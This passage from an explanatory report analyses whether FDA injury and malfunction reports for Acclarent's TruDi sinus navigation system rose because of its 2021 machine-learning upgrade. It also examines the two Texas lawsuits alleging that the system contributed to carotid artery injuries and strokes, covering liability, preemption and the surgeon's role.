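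The same reasoning applies to injuries, of which there was one before the upgrade and at least ten after it. Suppose that TruDi was equally risky throughout, and that average monthly use was k times as high in the later period. The probability that any one injury falls in the later period is then:

p = 50k ÷ (41 + 50k)

The chance that at least 10 of 11 injuries come after the upgrade is 11p¹⁰(1 − p) + p¹¹, where p is the chance that any one injury does. If monthly use stayed the same (k = 1), p is 0.55 and the chance is 1.4%. If monthly use tripled (k = 3), p is 0.79 and the chance is 28%. A similar calculation works for all 108 reports.

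| Average monthly use after the upgrade | Chance of at least 10 of 11 injuries in the later period | Chance of at least 100 of 108 reports in the later period |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 1.4% | Practically zero |
| 3 times as high | 28% | 0.007% |
| 5 times as high | 53% | 2.5% |
| 10 times as high | 80% | 57% |

In these figures, the one early injury report counts as one injured person, because Reuters counted reports before the upgrade and people after it. The figures are also valid only if people were equally likely to report an injury in both periods and each injury was independent of the others. Independence is doubtful, because the same surgeon performed both operations that allegedly led to strokes. Counting those two as one event raises the 1.4% to 2.3%.

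The percentages also overstate the evidence against TruDi if somebody calculated the contrast's probability only after noticing it. Among more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, a few will show a striking change by chance.

### How much did use grow?

TruDi was first used in cases at two facilities. By September 2023, the recall of software version 2.3.1 covered 141 units, probably navigation systems. More may have been in use, since some hospitals could have been running other versions.

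Steady growth from zero would be enough to triple average use. If monthly operations rose in a straight line from April 2018, the average would equal the level at month 20.5 for the first 41 months and the level at month 66 for the next 50, a 3.2-fold increase. If use levelled off at the time of the 2023 recall, the increase would be 2.9-fold. If growth kept accelerating, with use proportional to the square of the time since launch, it would be about eightfold.

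Acclarent's sales are only indirect evidence of how much TruDi was used. Integra LifeSciences (2023) put the company's US sales at about $110 million in 2022, and Medtech Insight reported that revenue was growing almost 10% a year. If TruDi's use had grown at only that rate, it would have risen about 1.4-fold between the midpoints of the two periods, and the chance of the injury pattern would be about 5%. But Acclarent already had an established balloon business when it launched TruDi, so TruDi's use probably grew faster than the company's revenue.

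Sales growth seems to have slowed later. In Insider Monkey's *Integra LifeSciences Holdings Corporation (NASDAQ:IART) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), Integra forecast about $80 million of Acclarent sales over three quarters, or about $107 million a year, slightly less than in 2022.

Integra LifeSciences (2025) reported ear, nose and throat revenue of $40.9 million for the third quarter of 2025, up from $40.6 million a year earlier. Sales of TruDi's disposable instruments grew, while sales of sinus balloons fell. Sales of the disposables would be a useful measure of how much TruDi is used, because surgeons use them up as they operate, but the company does not publish those sales separately.

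A roughly threefold increase therefore looks reasonable. A tenfold increase would explain all the reports without any change in safety or reporting, but it would require unusually late and rapid growth.

### Harder operations, new instruments and other software

The mix of operations may have changed as well as their number. Version 2, cleared in January 2020, extended TruDi's intended use to skull base surgery, according to Innolitics. These operations carry a higher risk of a cerebrospinal fluid leak because surgeons work against the bone below the brain and sometimes open that bone on purpose. The extension came 20 months before the upgrade, so it can explain the later rise only if surgeons took up the new use gradually. It also does not explain the two alleged strokes, because both followed balloon sinuplasty, which the first version already covered.

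Acclarent also added instruments, but only the Shaver Blade, cleared in July 2022, is known to have arrived after the upgrade. According to the manufacturer's summary, also on Innolitics, the blade cuts soft tissue, hard tissue and bone. Its listed uses include reaching the sphenoid sinus, removing tumours and draining abscesses that extend up to the dura, the outer membrane around the brain. A powered blade in the wrong place can do more damage than a probe, regardless of how good the software's labels are.

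The blade's effects are hard to separate from those of machine learning, though, because TruSeg's labels trigger the proximity warnings. A labeling error would matter more with a powered blade than with a balloon. Even if injuries rose only in shaver operations, investigators would still need to find out whether the cutting, the tracking or a missed warning caused the rise.

The pandemic covered roughly the last 18 of the 41 months before the upgrade, and hospitals postponed much non-urgent surgery in the spring of 2020. These postponements probably had a small effect on the total number of TruDi operations before the upgrade. If operations fell by half for six months and otherwise stayed steady, the total would have been only 7% lower. The pandemic may have had a larger effect by delaying hospitals' purchases of navigation systems, which would have shifted some of the growth in TruDi use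 to after the upgrade.

Conventional software changes may also have caused the rise in reports. Acclarent released several versions after the upgrade, and the FDA record of the curette recall lists two builds of version 2.3.1 (2.3.1.144 and 2.3.1.166). That recall involved a position error that was probably unrelated to machine learning. Comparing the years before and after September 2021 therefore measures the combined effect of everything Acclarent changed over that time, including ordinary code.

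### Did people report problems more readily?

Recalls probably prompted some reports. After the November 2021 recall of wrongly calibrated suction instruments, a surgeon who had earlier blamed a misplaced icon on poor registration could have recognized the calibration fault and reported it. The count would then show an old instrument fault as a new problem with the upgraded system.

Reports also arrive late. *Safety of EndoAnchors in real-world use*, a study of a device for repairing arteries, notes delays of days to months between an event and its report to the FDA. Delays this short could not produce a difference in the number of reports that lasted four years.

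Lawsuits can also generate reports, because a manufacturer that learns of an alleged injury from a lawsuit may have to report it. Only two cases are known, so they directly added a handful of reports at most. Law firms' advertising for clients seems to have come too late to contribute to the rise. Morgan & Morgan's *Dangerous Medical Device Recall*, an appeal to TruDi patients, mentions strokes in "recent news accounts", so the firm probably published it after the Reuters article. Such appeals could inflate any count made from 2026 onwards.

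Reports about a device can fall while surgeons use it more, and presumably can rise while they use it less. ENTtoday's *What Are Common Balloon Sinuplasty Complications* (2020) summarizes a study of 208 reports from 2008 to the start of 2019 about sinuplasty balloons made by Acclarent and two competitors. Use of the balloons rose steadily from 2012 to 2016, but reported events peaked in 2012 and 2014.

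Duplicate reports alone cannot explain the rise. Even if every later operation in the count had produced two reports and no earlier operation had, the 100 reports would describe 50 operations, or 12 a year, which is still five times the earlier rate.

Underreporting has the opposite effect, because more problems occurred than the FDA heard about. A constant rate of underreporting would not change the before-and-after ratio, but people may be especially unlikely to report faults in TruSeg. A surgeon can see a frozen screen or a misplaced icon but may never know that a warning should have appeared. The reports could therefore omit much of any harm that machine learning caused.

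### How often do these injuries happen anyway?

Surgeons in the United States perform more than 250,000 sinus operations a year, according to *Microdebrider complications in sinus surgery*. Surveys of routine sinus surgery generally find cerebrospinal fluid leaks in a few of every thousand operations. Carotid artery injuries are much rarer, well below one in a thousand, although the risk is higher in skull base surgery. Strokes from sinus surgery are too rare for their rate to be estimated reliably, and many follow damage to the carotid artery.

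At two leaks per thousand operations, the country would have about 500 leaks a year. But *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery*, a study of MAUDE reports from 2018 to 2022, found only 14 leaks across all sinus navigation systems. Many operations do not use navigation, and surgeons have no reason to report a leak to the FDA unless they suspect a device. Still, when so few leaks are reported, a small change in how often surgeons blame the navigation system can greatly change the count.

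A rough calculation for TruDi gives a similar result. If hospitals used each of 141 systems for two operations a week, 50 weeks a year, they would perform 14,100 operations annually. At two leaks per thousand operations, about 28 patients a year would have a leak even if TruDi never malfunctioned, or nearly 120 over 50 months. The ten or more injuries of all kinds reported in that time would be a small fraction of those expected leaks. The real number of operations could be much lower or higher, but ten injuries alone do not show that TruDi's patients fared worse than other sinus patients.

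The two alleged carotid injuries are more surprising, because balloon sinuplasty normally removes no bone and should carry less risk than the average sinus operation. They justify a close investigation of both operations, but two cases are too few to establish a rate.

Navigation in general seems to prevent injuries. *Skull-Base Surgery*, a review of surgical navigation, cites a meta-analysis by Vreugdenburg and colleagues that compared sinus surgery with and without navigation. The odds of a major complication with navigation were 0.36 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.75), and the odds of any complication were 0.58 times as high (0.37 to 0.92). If 1% of patients had a major complication without navigation, about 0.36% would have one with it.

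Surgeons also tend to choose navigation for harder cases. The American Academy of Otolaryngology endorses it for cases such as repeat operations, extensive polyps, and disease in the sphenoid sinus or touching the skull base. Patients who have navigated surgery may therefore suffer more injuries than the average sinus patient, even if navigation makes each operation safer. This evidence doesn't show whether TruSeg helped or harmed patients, because the meta-analysis compared navigation with no navigation. The upgrade could have made a beneficial system somewhat worse or better, and patients would still have been safer with navigation than without it.

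### How TruDi compares with its rivals

If reports about competing systems had also risen tenfold after September 2021, the cause would probably not be specific to TruDi. According to the FDA, TruDi's product code, PGW, also covers products from Brainlab, ClaroNav, Fiagon, Medtronic and Stryker.

BEUDAMED's *PSUR Report* (2026), produced by a tool that counts reports in FDA data, covers the whole code for four years:

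| Type of report under code PGW | July 2022 to June 2024 | July 2024 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 394 | 404 |
| Injury | 20 | 15 |
| Death | 0 | 1 |
| All | 414 | 420 |

The data for the second period ran only to May 2026. Reports about this kind of device stayed almost level over these years and show no sign of a continuing surge. But both periods came after the upgrade, and the count does not separate manufacturers, so it cannot show whether TruDi's rise was unusual. It also does not show which company's device the death report was about.

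If all TruDi reports were filed under the code, TruDi's average of two a month would be about one in nine of the code's reports. Injury reports make up 4% of reports under the code, compared with roughly 10% for TruDi after the upgrade. The 4% is a better comparison than the 1.2% in the MAUDE study of sinus navigation because it counts reports instead of events, though the TruDi figure counts injured people. Differences in reporting habits could still explain the gap.

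The most common product problem in BEUDAMED's later period was an incorrect, inadequate or imprecise reading, which appeared in 93 of 420 reports (22%). Imprecision made up 23% of events in the earlier MAUDE study. That study also found that the odds of a surgeon abandoning navigation were 1.5 times as high with imprecision as with other device problems (95% confidence interval 1.38 to 1.65). Many surgeons evidently notice the error and stop relying on the screen. The main complaint in the TruDi reports, a misplaced instrument, is therefore common with this technology.

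BEUDAMED found 13 reports of cerebrospinal fluid leaks in the same period. Its list of patient problems includes no code for stroke or arterial damage, which is consistent with the two alleged TruDi strokes having occurred in 2022 and 2023. If the upgrade had created a persistent danger to the carotid artery, more reports of these injuries might have followed, but the labels on reports are too crude to rule out such a danger.

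Even a count by manufacturer would be unfair if it covered only code PGW, because it would miss reports on Medtronic's navigated sinus blade, which Acclarent used as the predicate for its own. That blade is listed under HAW, a code for neurological instruments. The listing *STEALTHSTATION TREATMENT GUIDANCE PLATFORM* gives 18,435 reports under HAW, including 1,083 injuries and 52 deaths. Many concern brain surgery, so adding them all would exaggerate the problems of sinus navigation. *Image-Guided Surgical Device Failures in Functional Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022), another MAUDE analysis, searched among neurological devices for this or a similar reason.

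A fair recount would therefore start with product names and the type of operation. It would also account for how many operations used each manufacturer's products, since a company with half the market should receive more reports than one with 5%.

### What a valid test would need

A sound comparison would calculate the share of TruDi operations with a reported injury or malfunction under each software version. Researchers would merge duplicate reports and sort them by the date of surgery. They could get the total number of operations from the workstations' records or estimate it from sales of single-use instruments.

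Hospitals probably installed the upgrade at different times, so researchers could compare the change in each hospital's rate of reports after installation with the change over the same period at hospitals still using the old version. A recall letter or news story that reached all the hospitals at once would affect both groups, so it would be less likely to distort the result. Researchers would still have to compare similar operations, because a hospital might have started doing skull base surgery when it installed the software.

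Comparing software versions could show that the upgrade caused harm, but not whether machine learning was responsible. To test that, researchers would need to know whether the surgeon had switched on TruSeg or TruPath in each operation. Surgeons may use those features mainly in difficult cases, so simply comparing operations with and without them could make the features seem more dangerous than they are. Randomly assigning patients to surgery with or without the features would solve this problem. Otherwise, researchers would have to match patients by anatomy, earlier surgery and type of operation.

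Replaying the system logs, as described earlier, would then help identify how each injury happened. The logs would reveal a late or missing warning only if they also recorded which warnings appeared and when.

Serious injuries are too rare to be the main measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the injury rate at the usual 5% significance threshold, a study with two groups of equal size would need about 68 injuries in total. If one operation in 5,000 caused such an injury before the upgrade, each group would need about 114,000 operations. At the hypothetical 14,100 operations a year, each group would take about eight years to collect.

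Position errors should be much more common than injuries, so researchers could get a result sooner by counting them. If the icon were more than 3 mm off in 1% of operations, they could detect a doubling of that rate with about 2,300 operations in each group. They could test TruSeg's labels even faster, using stored scans that experts had already outlined.

The public reports alone could help test whether the upgrade caused the rise. Machine learning should not affect some malfunctions, such as a broken cable or a workstation that will not switch on. If reports of those faults also rose about tenfold after September 2021, growth in use or reporting would be the likely cause. If they stayed level while reports of late warnings and wrong labels rose, the case against TruSeg would be much stronger. A rise confined to misplaced icons would suggest first a problem with tracking, calibration or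 ordinary software.

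## What do the two Texas lawsuits allege, and what have the courts decided?

Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough each had a balloon sinuplasty with TruDi, and each alleges that its artificial intelligence (AI) contributed to a carotid artery injury and a stroke. Acclarent denies this, and no court is known to have decided who is right. Justice Brian Walker wrote the only detailed opinion so far, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (2024), which settled the procedural issue of whether Ralph could question the company before she sued.

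### The two operations

Ralph had her operation at a Fort Worth hospital on 23 June 2022, a date the AI Incident Database takes from a court filing. According to her lawsuit, the surgeon, Marc Dean, used TruDi to confirm the position of his instruments. He was working in the sphenoid sinus, where the bone over the carotid artery can be less than a millimetre thick.

Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean, and that damage to a carotid artery led to a blood clot. A clot in this artery can travel to the brain and block a vessel, causing a stroke. Ralph's stroke became apparent only after she had left the hospital, Reuters reported. According to a fundraising appeal, she spent five days in intensive care, and surgeons removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. More than a year later, she said she still had trouble walking without a brace and was trying to regain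 the use of her left arm.

Dean also operated on Fernihough, on 19 May 2023, according to the AI Incident Database. Fernihough alleges that her carotid artery "blew", that blood sprayed onto an Acclarent representative who was watching, and that she had a stroke the same day.

If Fernihough's account is right, investigators know roughly when the artery ruptured and could check where TruDi showed the instrument at that moment, provided the hospital saved the log. In Ralph's case, they might have to search the record of the whole operation.

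The operations took place about 9 and 20 months after Acclarent announced the upgrade. But no public record shows which software version either hospital was running, or whether Dean had switched on TruSeg or TruPath.

Both patients had the same surgeon, which is also hard to interpret. The cause could be his technique or a fault in equipment he used both times. He may also simply have used TruDi more than most surgeons, which would make him more likely to encounter any rare problem.

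### What Fernihough alleges about the launch

Fernihough's suit describes in more detail how Acclarent came to add AI to TruDi. She alleges that in 2021 Acclarent's president, Jeff Hopkins, was pushing to add it "as a marketing tool". She also alleges that company officials approached Dean about the plan and that he warned them "that there were issues that needed to be resolved".

The suit alleges that Acclarent then relaxed its safety standards so that it could launch sooner, and that it aimed for no more than 80% accuracy in "some of this new technology".

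Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning. A protective order keeps the material supporting Fernihough's claims from the public, and Hopkins did not respond to a request for comment.

The alleged warning and lowered standards, if company documents confirm them, would be more serious than a marketing motive, which doesn't make a feature unsafe. Even then, Acclarent may have fixed the problems before launch. Its design records should show the original target, who changed it, and how the software performed at release.

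### What "80% accuracy" could mean

The 80% figure means little unless one knows what Acclarent was measuring. These are some of the possibilities:

| What the company might have measured | What 80% would mean |
|---|---|
| Overlap between TruSeg's labels and an expert's | Acceptable or poor, depending on the structure and where the errors were |
| Voxels classified correctly across the whole scan | Very poor |
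| Scans whose labels needed no correction | Someone would have to correct one scan in five before surgery |
| Dangerous approaches that triggered a warning | The system would miss one in five |
| Position readings within 1 mm | About what Allen and colleagues found in real operations |

The second possibility would be very poor because most of a scan lies outside any one structure. Two eyes take up about 14 cubic centimetres, so if the scan covers 4,000, software that never labelled an eye would still classify 99.65% of the scan correctly for that task. The last possibility would be a good result, although the percentage is the same.

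The 80% goal also does not show how the software performed. The software may have exceeded the target, or 80% may have been a threshold for an early version. The phrase "some of this new technology" does not identify TruSeg or TruPath.

A poor labelling score would not by itself explain these injuries, because TruSeg probably did not label the carotid artery at launch, and a wrong label elsewhere should not move the instrument's icon. Fernihough would need to connect the alleged low standard to something that went wrong near her artery.

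### What Ralph sought before she sued

Texas Rule 202 lets a person ask a court for permission to take a deposition (sworn questioning outside the courtroom) before filing a lawsuit. Ralph applied to a court in Tarrant County on 15 August 2023, according to Bishop in *AI Litigation Update*, an article from the law firm Manatt.

At that stage, Ralph was considering three explanations. Dean might have been negligent. The doctor responsible for neuromonitoring, which tracks signals from the nervous system during surgery, might have misread them or failed to pass on a warning. Or the navigation system might have been defective, particularly in how it used AI to show the surgeon where he was.

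She already had a sworn statement from Dean and had questioned a representative of the neuromonitoring company. Her lawyer told the judge neither had established the cause. The neuromonitoring seemed to have worked properly, and the lawyer said Dean's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery".

If that is accurate, TruDi may have shown the instrument in the wrong place. The icon could also have been correct, with Dean misreading the scan or TruDi giving no warning because nobody had marked the artery.

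Ralph wanted Acclarent to identify the supplier of the AI component and explain how it decided to add AI. Her lawyer asked whether the company's own engineers had redesigned the software, and who had made sure it was not "making predictive guesses about the anatomy of the sinuses". She also requested documents, including any communications between Acclarent and Dean about the AI component misdirecting a surgeon. Such communications could help test Fernihough's later claim that Dean had warned the company.

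Ralph's lawyer said he was asking before suing because product liability cases are slow and expensive, and because her deadline to sue was 21 June 2024. He also feared that Acclarent would move the case to federal court and immediately ask the judge to dismiss it. A federal judge can dismiss a complaint with too few facts to make the claim plausible, and Acclarent held many of the facts.

The trial judge granted her request on 29 April 2024 and ordered Acclarent to submit to questioning by 1 June. After the judge refused to reconsider, Acclarent asked the Fort Worth appeals court on 21 May for mandamus, an order that corrects a lower court's clear error when an ordinary appeal would be inadequate.

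### Why the appeals court refused

On 7 June 2024, three appeals judges ruled for Acclarent. Under Rule 202, Ralph had to show that the likely benefit of the deposition outweighed its burden on the company. Walker wrote that her application mostly repeated the rule's wording and did not explain why she needed the answers before suing.

Ralph's lawyer argued that Acclarent should have to prove the burden, but the court rejected this. He also suggested that a company specializing in AI could use its AI to find the documents. The judges replied that electronic searches are not inherently cheap or quick.

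He told the trial judge that Acclarent had added AI "a couple of years before this incident", and that surgeons and hospitals had since complained of instruments ending up where they should not be. He also mentioned a voluntary recall that the company had given little explanation for. Walker treated these statements as an admission that Ralph already had evidence of a defect, which made it harder to argue that she needed more before suing.

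Acclarent announced the upgrade less than nine months before Ralph's operation, not two years before, as the lawyer said. Two years would have given the company much longer to receive complaints and act on them before she was hurt. The court didn't identify the recall he mentioned, but if he meant the one involving the curette, it began 15 months after her operation.

Acclarent's lawyer had offered a sworn statement that would name the AI supplier and address whether the FDA had approved the addition. Ralph's lawyer insisted that a deposition was necessary to get accurate and complete answers, but the court was not persuaded. The offer suggests that Acclarent could have answered both questions, which public records leave open, although the "supplier" may have been its sister company, Biosense Webster.

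The judges therefore did not rule on whether TruDi was defective or caused Ralph's stroke. They told the trial court to withdraw its order, and in the accompanying judgment Walker required Ralph to pay the costs of the proceeding.

Ralph's case continued in Dallas County, where she sued Acclarent and other defendants under a case number from 2024. Once a lawsuit has begun, a plaintiff can request documents and testimony without meeting Rule 202's test. In January 2025, Ralph asked the court to compel Dean to provide evidence.

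### Did Acclarent only distribute TruDi?

Acclarent says in court filings that it did not design or manufacture TruDi and only distributed it. This could be a strong defence, because under Texas law a company that only sells a product is generally not liable for defects it did not create.

The summary for the FDA clearance of version 2 partly supports Acclarent, listing it as the distributor and Biosense Webster (Israel) as the physical manufacturer. Biosense Webster's US company applied for the clearance, and a manager at the Israeli company wrote the summary.

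But the same document lists an Acclarent regulatory affairs manager as the FDA's contact and carries Acclarent's logo, so Acclarent was involved in more than delivery. "Physical manufacturer" also describes the company that built the system, which may not be the one that designed it. Under Texas law, a company that designs a product or component and puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer. The summary dates from January 2020, so it cannot show who designed software that Acclarent launched 20 months later.

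Even if Acclarent was only a seller, section 82.003 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code has exceptions. The patient has to prove that one applies. The most relevant are:

| When a seller can be liable | What bears on it here |
|---|---|
| It took part in the design, and the design caused the harm | Fernihough alleges that Acclarent chose to add AI and set an accuracy goal |
| It substantially controlled an inadequate warning or instruction that led to the harm | Acclarent published instructions for using TruDi |
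| It made a false factual claim on which the patient relied, leading to the harm | Acclarent advertised "consistent accuracy", but neither patient is known to have relied on this |
| It knew of the defect when it supplied the product, and the defect caused the harm | Fernihough alleges that Dean warned the company |
| The manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction | Biosense Webster has a US company, so this is less likely to help |

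The design exception looks most promising for the patients. Acclarent would struggle to argue that it was only a distributor if its staff set requirements for TruSeg or approved its test results. Its defence would be much stronger if Biosense Webster made those decisions and Acclarent only advertised the finished product. Internal design records should show which company made them.

The answer also affects which company pays. Johnson & Johnson owned both companies when the operations took place, but it sold Acclarent to Integra in 2024 and kept Biosense Webster. The defence would shift potential liability from Integra's subsidiary towards Johnson & Johnson's, unless the sale contract divides the costs differently. Texas law generally requires a manufacturer to cover an innocent seller's losses in a product liability case.

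### What the patients have to prove

A patient can allege a design defect, which affects every unit, a manufacturing defect, which makes a particular unit differ from its design, or a marketing defect, which is an inadequate warning or instruction. Strict product liability depends on whether the product was defective, while negligence depends on whether the company acted carelessly. Fernihough's allegations about rushing and lowered standards therefore matter most for negligence.

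To decide whether a product's design is defective, Texas courts weigh its usefulness against its risks and normally require proof of a safer alternative design. One suit alleges that TruDi was "arguably safer before integrating changes in the software". The old software is a natural candidate for the alternative, since the company had already built and sold it.

Acclarent could reply that the old version lacked proximity warnings, so going back to it would remove a safeguard. The patients would then need evidence that the new features created more danger than they prevented, which the rise in reports to the FDA cannot provide.

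A manufacturing defect would not need to involve AI. In her application, Ralph called the product a "Navigation Balloon Dilation System", which suggests she meant the balloon as well as the navigation software. If the balloon had a badly calibrated sensor, TruDi could have shown the balloon in the wrong place even if its software worked correctly. No public evidence shows that this happened.

The marketing claim is difficult for a different reason. Medical device makers generally owe their warnings to the doctor, who is supposed to weigh the risks for the patient, so a patient has to show that a better warning would have changed what the doctor did. Fernihough's claim that Dean had already warned Acclarent could help prove that the company knew of a problem, but it could also weaken her marketing claim, because Acclarent could argue that Dean knew about the problem and used TruDi anyway.

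Besides proving a defect, the patient has to prove that it was a substantial cause of the injury and that the injury would not have happened without it. If the alleged defect is a misplaced icon, this means showing that the icon was wrong, that Dean relied on it, and that a correct one would have kept the instrument or balloon away from the artery.

The patient must prove that a software fault more likely than not caused her injury, but Acclarent does not have to prove what did. If the evidence leaves a software fault, poor registration and a surgeon's misjudgement equally likely, each has a probability of about one-third, and the patient loses even though no other explanation is more likely than hers.

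In *Nissan Motor Co. v. Armstrong* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court held that a car's sudden acceleration did not by itself prove a defect and that the driver needed evidence of a specific fault. It also ruled that the trial judge should not have let the jury use a large collection of other customers' complaints as proof. Ralph and Fernihough could face the same objection if they rely on the roughly 100 TruDi reports without showing that the incidents were similar to theirs.

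Another obstacle is that federal law generally bars private parties in lawsuits from using as evidence the reports that hospitals and their staff make to the FDA. The bar does not cover manufacturers' reports, which may include results from their own investigations.

Either patient could win without proving that machine learning failed, because a fault in tracking, calibration or ordinary software could be enough. A verdict for either of them would therefore show that TruSeg was at fault only if the judge or jury based it on that feature. Likewise, a verdict for Acclarent based on the distributor defence would not show whether TruSeg was at fault.

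### Does federal law block the claims?

Ralph feared that federal law would preempt, or override, her claim. Whether it does depends largely on how the device reached the market.

A 1976 federal law stops states from imposing requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker lead, the wire that connects the device to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead through the 510(k) route. The justices reasoned that the agency had checked whether it was equivalent to an older product and had not required a particular design.

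In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court reached the opposite result for a balloon catheter with premarket approval. The FDA had reviewed that catheter's safety in detail, and the manufacturer needed permission for design changes that affected safety. Patients can still sue over an approved device, but only if the state rule they invoke matches a federal requirement, which leaves them with fewer claims.

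TruDi resembles the pacemaker lead. If Acclarent added TruSeg without a new submission, its preemption argument is even weaker, because the FDA would not have set any requirement for TruSeg that state law could contradict when the operations took place.

However, the patients probably could not win just by proving that someone should have asked the FDA to review TruSeg. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court blocked state claims that a company had deceived the FDA to obtain a 510(k) clearance, because policing that kind of deception is the agency's job. The patients would still need to show that the device was defective or that the company was careless under state law.

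*Judge Dismisses Case Alleging Defective Heart Device Caused Death, Allows Amendment* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Dallas found a family's claims preempted but gave them 28 days to revise their complaint. That ruling would be a useful guide to the TruDi lawsuits only if the heart device had also been cleared through the 510(k) route.

An Arizona judge blocked the negligence claims in a case over spinal screws but allowed the design claims, according to *Arizona Federal Judge Finds Certain Claims For Defective Screws Are Preempted* (2026). *Miss. Federal Judge Trims Claims Against Surgical Robot Maker But Allows Amendment* (2026) covers a product closer to TruDi, a robotic surgical navigation system. The judge dismissed some claims against its maker but did not treat the patient's failure to cite Mississippi's product liability law as grounds for ending the case.

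Texas law also gives manufacturers a rebuttable presumption that they are not liable if a product met mandatory federal safety standards for the risk that caused the injury, or if the government approved it after fully considering its risks and benefits. Acclarent or Biosense Webster could try to use this rule, but 510(k) clearance may not qualify because it is based on a comparison with another device.

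### The surgeon's responsibility

TruDi does not move the instrument, so Dean's decisions matter even if the icon was wrong. A court could ask whether he checked the icon against a visible landmark, how the system was registered, and whether he should have recognized the problem from the endoscope image. No court is known to have found that he made a mistake. His lawyer told Reuters that he could not comment because of patient privacy and ongoing litigation.

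Neither patient appears to be suing Dean. Ralph called him a "nonparty" in a January 2025 motion, and Reuters describes Fernihough's defendants as Acclarent and several manufacturers. The patients' reasons are not public, but Texas law makes doctors harder to sue. A patient suing a doctor must provide an expert report early in the case, and Texas caps damages against doctors for pain and other non-financial harm at $250,000. That cap doesn't apply to claims against a device maker.

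The companies can still try to blame the surgeon, because Texas law lets defendants ask the jury to assign a share of responsibility to someone the patient has not sued. Suppose a jury sets damages at $1 million and assigns 50% of the responsibility to the surgeon, 40% to the manufacturer and 10% to the distributor. The patient would collect $500,000 from the two companies and nothing from the surgeon. If the jury instead held the manufacturer 51% responsible, the patient could generally collect the whole $1 million from it.

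Bishop asks how courts will divide liability among the AI supplier, the device maker and the medical provider. Texas already has a method for this, but a jury would need good evidence about the cause to choose sensible percentages of liability. Doctors were worried about their own liability before these cases became widely known. Law360 (2024), a legal news service, reported that some who planned to operate with AI devices had begun to seek legal protection.

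Dean's relationship with Acclarent complicates his role as a witness. Reuters found in a federal database of payments to doctors that he began consulting for the company in 2014 and received more than $550,000 in fees through 2024. At least $135,000 of that was related to TruDi. Ralph's lawyer told the trial court that Dean was Acclarent's highest-paid consultant and researcher.

Integra said that Dean no longer consults on TruDi and that payments to him after it bought Acclarent were for meals. Companies commonly pay surgeons for advice, and the payments do not show that he did anything wrong.

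If Dean defends TruDi, the patients can cite the fees as a reason to doubt him, and if he says that it misled him, Acclarent can argue that he is protecting himself from blame. Logs and scans would be better evidence than his account alone, because neither depends on his memory or interests.

### Where the cases stand

Both lawsuits were ongoing when Reuters published its investigation on 9 February 2026. Two days later, Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026) reported that a federal judge in Fort Worth had urged the two sides in a suit over AI-guided surgical tools to resolve a dispute over evidence themselves, and had warned them of the possible dangers of failing to do so. The plaintiff, almost certainly Fernihough, is a woman suing for strict product liability and negligence.

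As of early December 2026, neither case had a publicly reported settlement, trial date or ruling on whether TruDi was defective.
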